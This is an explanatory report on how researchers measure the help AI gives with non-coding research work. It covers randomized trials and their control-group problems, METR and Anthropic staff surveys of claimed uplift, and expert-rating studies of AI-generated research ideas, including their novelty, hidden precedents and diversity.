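# Measuring how much AI helps with research work other than coding

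## What is being measured when AI helps with research other than coding?

Besides writing code, scientists use AI models to suggest research questions, discuss the design of experiments, look for explanations of odd results and redraft papers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Message logs show how much people use AI, but not whether the science got better or was finished sooner. That is harder to measure because most of this work ends when somebody judges it good enough.

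Much of the interest in this question comes from AI research itself. If AI speeds up the people who build AI, new models arrive sooner, and companies and governments have less time to prepare for them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics to track this process. They observed that existing evaluations mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing between them.

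Later work has not closed that gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. It is therefore unclear how far the estimate applies to messier work. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

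### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a person's or team's work, compared with the same work done without it or with a weaker AI. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, such as the paper that a researcher who used a chatbot last month would have written without it. Nobody can observe that paper, so a study has to find a substitute.

The most trustworthy substitute comes from a randomized trial, in which experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Each group is called a condition, and the group without AI (or with the older AI) is the control group. Random assignment should make talent and experience roughly equal across the groups, so the experimenters can attribute a large enough difference in results to the AI. Uplift is the average result with AI minus the average result without it. When the result is a time, researchers usually divide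 instead and report a multiple such as 1.8x.

The measured effect of AI can also be negative. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). "Uplift" is an awkward word for such a result, and organisations use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for these trials, notes that the UK AI Safety Institute used the term for help given to people planning harm, while OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next, which don't involve human performance.

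### Control groups that won't hold still

Much of the practical knowledge about running such studies is unpublished. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, collected some of it in July and August 2025 by interviewing 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and the largest group of studies concerned biology and biological risk, so the findings provide little direct evidence about research work. But the difficulties the interviewees described come from the comparison itself and would apply to research at least as strongly.

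The benefit of AI is difficult to measure partly because the baseline differs between studies and changes over time. Some studies gave the control group a search engine, while others gave it a human expert or other software, and each choice produces a different result for the same model. AI has also become part of ordinary tools, so "without AI" now describes fewer workplaces. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem: if every study compares a new model with whatever people already had, each gain looks modest and the total goes unnoticed. For instance, five successive gains of 1.2x multiply to about 2.5x.

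Users' skill with AI also changes. One interviewee said that a person who has never used a chatbot may show almost no uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use one. A trial therefore measures the combined effect of the model and its users' skill at the time. Practitioners suggested testing that skill at recruitment, randomizing separately within skill levels, or training everyone first.

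People in the control group may use AI anyway, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug. If AI truly adds 10 points to a score and 30% of the control group secretly use it with the same benefit, the control average rises by 3 points and the measured uplift is only 7. The interviewees' remedies included locked-down laptops, monitoring, and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. In longer studies in realistic settings, control participants use AI more, and the AI company is more likely to update the model partway through. Both problems make it harder to study research projects, which can last months.

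By early 2026, METR was struggling to get developers to work without AI. It had started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again randomizing whether AI was allowed on each task. Some people declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. The missing people and tasks were the ones where AI was likely to help most, so METR considered its estimate a probable lower bound and very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown. Trials of other research work could have the same problem, because a scientist who drafts every paper with a chatbot has no more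 reason to volunteer for a month without one.

One solution is to drop the no-AI condition and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) is a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which gives the reported speed-up of 1.8x. The design doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI. It also worked smoothly because the task comes with a score, the script's running time.

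An easier way to estimate how long work takes without AI is to ask people to remember. *Dr. Claw* (2026), an evaluation of an AI workspace for researchers, logged seven participants with PhD-level training in AI as they used the tool, and had raters score the output of each research stage without knowing which condition it came from. But the figures for time spent without AI came from the participants' recollection of tasks from the past month, and careful rating of the output doesn't make those figures more accurate.

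### Why most research has no score

Programming is relatively easy to measure because a program often comes with a test suite, a set of automatic checks that it either passes or fails. The task is finished when the checks pass, so the time it took is a useful measure. Research projects, such as finding out why a language model gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English, rarely have checks like these.

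Research work other than coding starts with choosing a question. Writing one down takes a minute, but a researcher who does it in a minute is not necessarily better than one who takes a month. There is no check for whether the question is worth the next six months of work, and any evidence comes only at the end of that time.

Designing the experiment poses the same problem, though it looks more technical. The researcher has to decide which medical questions to use, who translates them and who grades the answers. If the translations are clumsy, the experiment will still run without an error message, but the researcher won't be able to tell a weak model from a weak translator. Each extra control makes the design stronger but more expensive, so the researcher has to judge when to stop adding them.

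Running the experiment is the stage closest to coding, and tests do help here because they can confirm that the script finished and saved its results. The value of those results depends on the two earlier choices.

The next step is interpreting the results. Suppose the Spanish answers score 8 points lower. The fastest researcher accepts the first explanation that fits, so measuring speed rewards the wrong habit. A slower researcher looks for another explanation, finds that the graders marked Spanish answers more harshly, and writes a less exciting but more accurate paper.

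Writing up has no natural end either, because a draft can always improve, and authors tend to stop when they reach a deadline. Readers also disagree about the result. When considering whether to count defects in AI-generated work, Chan and colleagues note that defects are relatively straightforward to define in code, but that reasonable people differ over what counts as one in a scientific paper, and that it may surface long after publication. They similarly note that researchers can seem unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough.

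Studies of research work other than coding record a proxy, something countable that stands in for what they are trying to measure. A reviewer's score can be a proxy for the quality of an idea, and the number of experiments a proxy for progress. Proxies are especially likely to mislead when AI is involved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a score that rises because AI made the text more fluent or longer, without improving the ability the score was supposed to reflect.

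### Help from AI and work by AI

AI-assisted work is done by people using AI, while AI-generated work is produced by an AI alone. Only studies of AI-assisted work measure uplift directly, but people often cite both kinds of study as evidence for the same claim. If reviewers prefer a model's research ideas to a professor's, that is evidence about the quality of the model's ideas, but it doesn't show what would happen if the professor used the model. She might choose its best idea and improve it, ignore the model, or convince herself to pursue its worst idea.

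In practice, people mix the two. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask the AI what to investigate, whereas those who already have a specific question usually ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. Both kinds of project count as AI-assisted work, but the AI does a very different share of the thinking in each.

Chan and colleagues propose trials that separate these things by giving the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to teams of people with AI. As an invented example, suppose raters score the resulting research plans at 5.0 for people alone, 6.0 for the teams and 6.5 for AI alone. The uplift is 1.0 point, so the people benefited from AI, but the teams scored half a point lower than AI alone. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this difference between team and AI the "cyborg gap" and suggests tracking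 it to see when, and in which fields, humans stop adding anything.

A trial's result depends heavily on the rules for how people and AI work together, so Chan and colleagues want the experimenters to fix those rules in advance. A person who only reviews the AI's output is doing a different job from one who takes over parts of the task. The participants' expertise also matters. So does the choice of tasks, because teams tend to do better on ambiguous, long-running problems and AI alone on well-defined ones. Recruiting people with the right skills is expensive, and Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such trials as only moderate.

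### Speed gain and value gain

Even with a perfect trial, researchers must choose which kind of gain to report. A speed gain is how much faster people do given tasks, while a value gain is how much more their whole output is worth. In a survey report from May, METR (2026) illustrated the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important for her project.

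Suppose a researcher normally spends her entire 40-hour week on experiments. One week, she uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 40, and spends the other 39 hours on experiments as usual. Without AI, the same output would have taken 79 hours, so she appears to be working almost twice as fast (79/40 ≈ 1.98). But the project hardly needed the dashboard. She ran slightly fewer experiments than in a normal week and has a nicer way to view them, so AI added almost no value.

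METR (2026) worked out the general relation in a separate note that month, which uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI made it quicker. In the note's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time per piece of code but doesn't change the time per document, so she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code.

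- Her old workload would take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed gain of 33%.
- Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, a speed gain of 50%.
- If value is the square root of documents times pieces of code, it rises from √16 to √32, a value gain of 41%.

The value gain falls between the two speed gains, and METR shows that this holds more generally under some simplifying assumptions. The main assumption is a strong one: people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to get the most value. When AI makes one kind of task five times faster, the same calculation gives gains of 67%, 124% and 200%, so the choice of definition can affect the result more than anything the experimenters do.

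Real figures show the same spread. From transcripts of AI-assisted coding by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time savings of between 1.5x and 13x on the tasks where they used AI, but the note's author believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The gap between time savings and productivity could be wide for research. If AI writes the analysis code in almost no time but choosing the question takes as much thought as ever, a large speed gain at one stage may add little to the project's value.

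### What a study can record

The available measures fall into five families.

| Measure | What it observes | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People's own estimate of their gain | Whatever they misjudge about work they never did without AI | Little; METR paid about 70% of its survey respondents, $200 each on average |
| Expert rating | Quality as specialists see it | Whether the idea works in practice | Hours of scarce specialists' time |
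| Later outcome | What became of the work, such as the result of carrying out an idea | Recent work, and the part luck played | Months or years, plus the price of the research |
| Count | Experiments run, papers finished, lines of code | Whether any of them was worth doing | Little, once logs exist |
| Time | Hours to a finished task or a decision | Quality, and thinking away from the screen | Tracking software, or participants paid by the hour |

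Researchers can use any of these measures with or without a randomized trial, because the trial determines only who gets the AI, not what researchers record at the end. A count from company logs may be accurate even if there is no control group to compare it with, and a well-run trial can still use a poor measure.

Companies tend to start with data they already collect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. It includes researchers' own views and how they spend their time, but the outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capability, none of which measures whether a research idea was good.

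Trials cost far more than surveys, and METR expects them to become more expensive because the extra effort of working without AI grows as the tools improve. The LessWrong post estimates that testing one new model would cost roughly $10,000, using 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. Testing with experts in a field such as AI research might cost ten times as much. These estimates cover participants' time, but a study of research ideas or papers would also require paying expert raters.

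## Can researchers say how much AI helps them?

The easiest way to measure how much AI helps with research is to ask the researchers. A survey needs no control group or expert raters, and it can cover work that logs don't record, such as puzzling over an odd result. But respondents have to estimate what they would have done without AI, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

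Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It recruited them mostly through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. METR warns that people who complete such a survey may have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it.

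METR mainly wanted to know the value gain, so it put that question in three ways:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, all without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answers were between 1.4x and 2x. The median answer to a separate question about speed was 3x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the others, because it also counts time saved on low-value extras such as dashboards, and was surprised that the gap wasn't wider.

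Asking three times also let METR check whether people's answers agreed. Somebody who would have needed two months should also say she would have produced half the value, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. The number of copies should usually be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate, but METR did not clearly find that either. METR also gave each respondent points for suspicious answers, such as working time that added up to 150% or more, and removed the 10 people (out of 359) who scored above five. The remaining answers were moderately correlated.

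That is a fairly weak test, because a researcher who believes that AI has doubled the value of her work will say so in all three answers, even if she is wrong. Looking back, the respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3x, close to the 32% that developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed they had gained. Those developers had actually worked more slowly with AI, and had overestimated its effect on their task times by about 40 percentage points. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3x could still be right for them.

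METR's employees reported smaller value gains than any other group. They may know about the 2025 trial and correct their estimates for it, or they may overcorrect. AI may also help less with the work they do. METR weakly favors the first explanation, which would mean many other respondents overestimate their gains.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described work that METR doubted current AI agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It couldn't judge the last two. The check was informal and covered only the most extreme answers, so it is poor evidence about the typical respondent who said 2x.

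### Why ideas are harder to estimate than code

To answer the question about months, a respondent has to recall what she delivered, decide how she would have produced something equally valuable without AI, and guess how long that would have taken. A programmer can at least base her guess on experience, such as a similar tool that took her two days to build by hand in 2023.

A researcher who gets a hypothesis from a chatbot can't know when she would have had it otherwise. She might have thought of it herself the next morning, heard it from a colleague a month later, or never had it at all. Researchers can also misjudge how much AI helps them interpret results. When an AI explains a strange result in ten seconds, the researcher feels that she has saved an afternoon. If the explanation is wrong, she has lost time, but she may not find out until long after she has filled in the survey.

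Researchers also find it hard to separate a model's contribution from people's. Anthropic described this problem in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others the credit became less clear once Anthropic knew the full timeline. Anthropic followed up only positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had underrated.

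Subtracting the 40 points found in METR's trial would not reliably correct survey answers. The trial covered 16 developers, coding with the tools of early 2025, and METR knows of no other study that has used both a survey and a field experiment with the same people on the same measure. Nobody has measured the corresponding error for ideas or interpretations, so its size is unknown, and researchers could even be underestimating how much AI helps them there.

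### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Limiting the question to those projects is useful because it excludes dashboards and other extras. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

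Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes the poll, which was informal and optional. Staff answered on Slack, and a quick estimate was enough. They chose from eight options: 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more. Anyone who had not used the model in a meaningful way was told to skip the question, which probably removed some of the people who had gained least.

The system card's 4x figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root. 4x was not an answer that people could choose. If four people answer 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 20x, the geometric mean is about 3.7x and the ordinary mean is about 6.6x, so using the geometric mean limits the influence of extreme answers. Anthropic considers the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but is very unsure of the number itself, partly because staff move to different kinds of work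 as the models improve.

The meaning of 4x is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique by an AI safety organisation, starts from the most literal reading, that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely and estimates the real gain at about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering alone. These are low-confidence guesses, but they imply that AI helps less with the other parts of research than with engineering.

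The difference matters for forecasts. In Redwood Research's rough model, the speed of algorithmic progress in AI scales with the speed of labour to the power 0.55, so staff who worked 4x faster would make it about 2.15x faster. Algorithms account for about two thirds of all AI progress, so overall progress would speed up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75x. Doubling the overall speed would require staff to work about 5.3x faster. Anthropic, however, estimated that a doubling would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. The two may be using "uplift" to mean different things.

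Commenters on the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised further doubts. One said that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it sped up before they notice the tasks that now hold them back. Another recalled that in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%. Yet when the company surveyed 16 staff about Opus 4.6, its current model that month, the median reported uplift was 100%, with answers from 30% to 700%. Both figures could be right, because a company can speed up much less than its employees do if some steps, such as waiting for computing power, take as long as before.

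METR examined that 16-person survey in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Its criticism concerns a question about capability: could Opus 4.6, with three months of modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher? Anthropic relied on the answers to argue that the model was not close to automating research. METR found several problems:

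- Sixteen people is a small sample.
- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.
- The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.

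Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR concluded that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

These flaws would make AI look less capable than it is, whereas the Slack poll probably made it look more helpful. Small choices about wording and follow-up can bias a staff survey in either direction.

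### Asking about one activity at a time

A single figure for all of a researcher's work doesn't show whether AI helped her think or only helped her code. Some surveys have asked about activities separately, though not in much detail. In July 2025, Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025) found that tech workers considered language models more useful for general tasks, such as search, explanation and writing, than for technical or specialised ones. But half of them used the models for two hours a week or less, so the finding describes an earlier stage of AI use.

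Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported a 50% productivity gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, covered time spent and volume of output for 11 activities. Most were kinds of programming, but they also included high-level design and planning, data science, and learning. Generating hypotheses and interpreting results were not listed. Respondents could answer only in words, from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so the answers can't be converted into a numerical uplift for each activity.

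Anthropic's later survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview came closer to covering research judgement, although it was about what the model could do rather than how much it helped. About 13 thought the model could already manage a day-long task by itself as well as an entry-level employee, but only about two thought it understood the organisation's priorities that well.

Separate answers for each activity would also help check the overall figure. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time coding and 60% on everything else. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, her usual work would still take 60% as long as before, a speed-up of at most 1.67x. To reach 4x, she would have to finish it in 25% of the time, so the other work would have to go at least 2.4 times faster (60/25). If she reports 4x, she is therefore implying, perhaps without realising it, that AI greatly speeds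 up the rest of her work, such as reading, planning, interpretation and meetings. METR asked its respondents how they divided their time and how much they used AI for each activity. It mentions this kind of check as possible future work but has not yet done it.

### Better surveys

The best argument for surveys is that the other methods have limitations too. METR notes that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, that trials are very expensive, and that usage data come from people who chose to use AI for particular tasks. A survey can reach hundreds of people in many jobs, and a company can run one on a model that outsiders have never seen. For research other than coding, a survey may also be the only way to learn that an idea in a paper began as a chatbot's suggestion.

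METR mainly advises defining the question carefully, in terms of value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers already have to judge whether spending on AI is worthwhile, so their answers may be better grounded. Redwood Research would rather have an outside organisation ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them at length, even if they are not a representative sample. These employees might give more precise answers, but they may also share assumptions about AI.

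METR also wants to survey the same people again. They predicted a value gain of 2.5x for March 2027, and METR could compare that prediction with what they report then. This would identify people whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong, but the forecasts and the later reports would both still be beliefs.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR gives this little weight because the question was hypothetical, an AI roughly estimated the salaries, and employers get most of the benefit of faster work. METR suggests that next time some respondents should actually lose access for a month. People would then have more reason to answer honestly, and researchers could compare what those respondents had said about working without AI with how the month went.

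## Does AI help people produce better research ideas, as experts rate them?

A study can ask other specialists to rate researchers' ideas instead of relying on the researchers' own estimates of how much AI helped. These raters don't have to imagine what would have happened without AI, because they read ideas produced with and without it. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of ideas differ in nothing but the use of AI, and most of the procedure is meant to ensure that.

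### How an idea-rating study works

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, to write one idea each. They compared these with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024.

Si and colleagues first chose seven topics, including factuality, coding and safety, all within research on how to word instructions to a language model. Each person picked a topic, and the AI system wrote an idea on the same one. If the AI had chosen duller topics than people did, its ideas might have scored badly because of the topics.

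Every idea then has to fit the same template, so that raters don't compare a two-line suggestion with a worked-out proposal. Si and colleagues used a template with a title, the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. The AI's ideas still ran longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ideas. Si and colleagues also had a language model rewrite all the ideas in one style.

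Raters score the ideas against a rubric. The 2024 rubric had five scales from 1 to 10:

- novelty, or how far the idea departs from existing work
- excitement, or how interesting and important the project would be
- feasibility, or how practical it would be to carry out
- expected effectiveness, or how likely the method is to work well
- an overall score

Rubrics vary between studies. *Dr. Claw* also scored how well an idea covered the literature and how clearly it defined the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half based on real papers from 2026. Its overall scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 had no midpoint, so every reviewer had to lean towards acceptance or rejection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises using the same rubric in every condition and warns against redefining quality after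 the fact.

The experimenters then assign ideas to raters at random. Si and colleagues let each of their 79 reviewers choose two preferred topics and how many ideas to read, from two to seven. They then assigned ideas at random within those limits. Every reviewer got at least one human idea and one AI idea, and nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution. Each idea received two to four reviews. Si and colleagues paid $300 per idea, a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas, and $25 for each of the 298 reviews, about $27,000 in total.

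The last step is a statistical analysis that allows for harsh and lenient raters. Suppose a lenient rater gives one AI idea 8 and one human idea 7, while a harsh rater gives one AI idea 4 and four human ideas 3 each. Both raters think the AI ideas are one point better. But the AI ideas average 6.0 and the human ideas 3.8, so the raw gap is 2.2 points. A mixed-effects model corrects for this by splitting each score into parts:

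score = overall average + effect of the condition + rater's leniency + quality of that idea + chance

The model estimates the parts together, so it attributes the harsh rater's low marks to the rater and not to the human ideas. Si and colleagues fitted such a model. They also used a simpler method, subtracting each rater's average score for human ideas from the same rater's average for AI ideas. Two other tests treated each review or each idea, respectively, as a separate data point. The second is more cautious, because three reviews of one idea provide less information than reviews of three different ideas.

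### AI ideas against experts' ideas in 2024

Si and colleagues included two AI conditions. In one, the AI system ranked its own ideas and submitted the best. In the other, the paper's first author chose from the system's ideas by hand. These are the average scores across reviews:

| Score (1–10) | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
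| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

For the ideas that the AI ranked itself, only the novelty advantage was statistically significant in all three tests. It was 0.8 points, a little under half a standard deviation. The small deficit in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

The study compared the AI's best ideas with human ideas that were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded duplicates and ran a five-round tournament to find the strongest.

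The study also did not measure uplift, because no experts used the AI system to develop their own ideas. In the closest condition, a person chose among the AI's ideas, and those ideas scored about half a point higher overall than the ones the AI selected itself. This suggests that human judgement helped, but only one person chose the ideas, and the main tests compared each AI condition with the human ideas, not with the other AI condition.

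The overall scores also depend on what raters value. In the 2024 study, they correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10). Scientists seem to apply different standards when they consider whether to use an idea themselves. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models proposed from the scientists' own recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A hypothesis's likelihood of being true mattered about two and a half times as much as its novelty to whether scientists wanted to adopt it.

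These scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel, but more feasible, more probable and more worth adopting. A model that makes familiar suggestions could therefore score badly when experts rate novelty and well when they rate whether they would work on the idea. Either rating is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet, and Si and colleagues proposed a follow-up in which researchers would carry out the ideas.

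### Earlier work that raters miss

A rater can recognise an idea as old only if she knows the earlier paper or finds it. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent an average of 32 minutes per idea, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. The reviewers looked for relevant work, but nobody had told them to suspect copying.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to do that. The experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method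 combined two or three earlier works without credit.

For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach any author. Two of the four published examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how uncertain a language model is. The earlier paper had described the same structure as a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of the method also matched.

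Copying on this scale could change the 2024 result. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas in that study had hidden precedents, and raters gave them the average novelty score of 5.64 when they should have given them a 2. Correcting those scores would lower the AI average by 0.24 × 3.64, or about 0.87 points, to 4.77, slightly below the human average of 4.84. But if the same share of human ideas had hidden precedents and their scores were corrected the same way, the human average would fall to about 4.16, and most of the AI's advantage would remain.

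The experts checked no human-written proposals, so nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers also reinvent existing methods, and an expert told to look for copying may find some in a colleague's proposal. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that their instructions could have biased the experts. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The confirmed figure includes those corrections, but there is still no human figure to compare it with. A better check would mix human and AI proposals, hide which is which, and give the experts the same instructions for both.

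The software that Gupta and Pruthi tested can't yet reliably spot copied ideas for the raters. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When they gave a language model both the proposal and its source, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When the model first had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they submitted to it. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right paper, and newer models with better search may do this more reliably.

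### Ideas from people who use AI

Studies of people working with AI come closer to measuring uplift, but they often lack a control group or expert ratings. *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had neither. In the summer of 2025, 54 researchers, mostly PhD students, used an AI system running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to turn keywords into a research proposal in 35 to 40 minutes.

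Liu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of control. At the lowest level, people supplied keywords and chose an idea, and the AI did the rest. At the middle level, they could also select literature and request changes to whole sections. At the highest, they could edit the text directly and respond to the AI's criticism. The study could test whether more control helped, but it could not test whether AI helped because every participant used it.

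Participants then filled in a questionnaire on how well the system had supported their creativity. The average was 59.7 out of 100 with low control, 53.1 with medium and 63.2 with high. Their ratings of the effort involved were almost identical, between 50 and 53. None of these differences was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 160 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could easily have missed a real one.

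The interviews suggest why such questionnaires can't replace expert ratings. One participant enjoyed getting a proposal so quickly but said the tool made it too easy to produce more ideas than anyone could carry out. Others liked the proposals at first but later doubted they would work in the lab. Many said they had spent their effort checking citations and methods they hadn't chosen. Scores given right after the session would miss most of these problems.

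AI assistance has not clearly improved the scores that human reviewers give to research work. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 short research proposals from student teams and found no significant advantage for teams that used AI.

Grant committees also rate ideas when they decide what to fund. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of proposals that two large universities submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding.

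Nobody randomized the use of AI, so scientists who adopted chatbots early may also have been better at winning grants. AI may also have improved the wording without changing the science. The same analysis found that AI-assisted proposals tended to resemble ideas that had already won funding. This may partly explain their success, but it could also be a loss for the field that no individual reviewer would notice.

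### Better ideas that are more alike

A rater who reads one idea at a time can't tell that 40 other people have proposed the same thing. To measure the variety of a set, researchers usually convert each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two ideas, with embeddings *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

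similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Their system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 per topic with the same method and kept 138. Producing eight times as many ideas yielded only about 45% more distinct ones. The counts depend on the cut-off, which Si and colleagues chose after reading pairs of ideas.

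Another measure is spread, the average squared distance of the ideas from the centre of their set. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of 100 AI proposals and 100 human papers on each topic. The AI titles had 0.76 times the spread of the human titles. Titles indicate only the general direction of a project, so two projects with very different methods could have similar titles.

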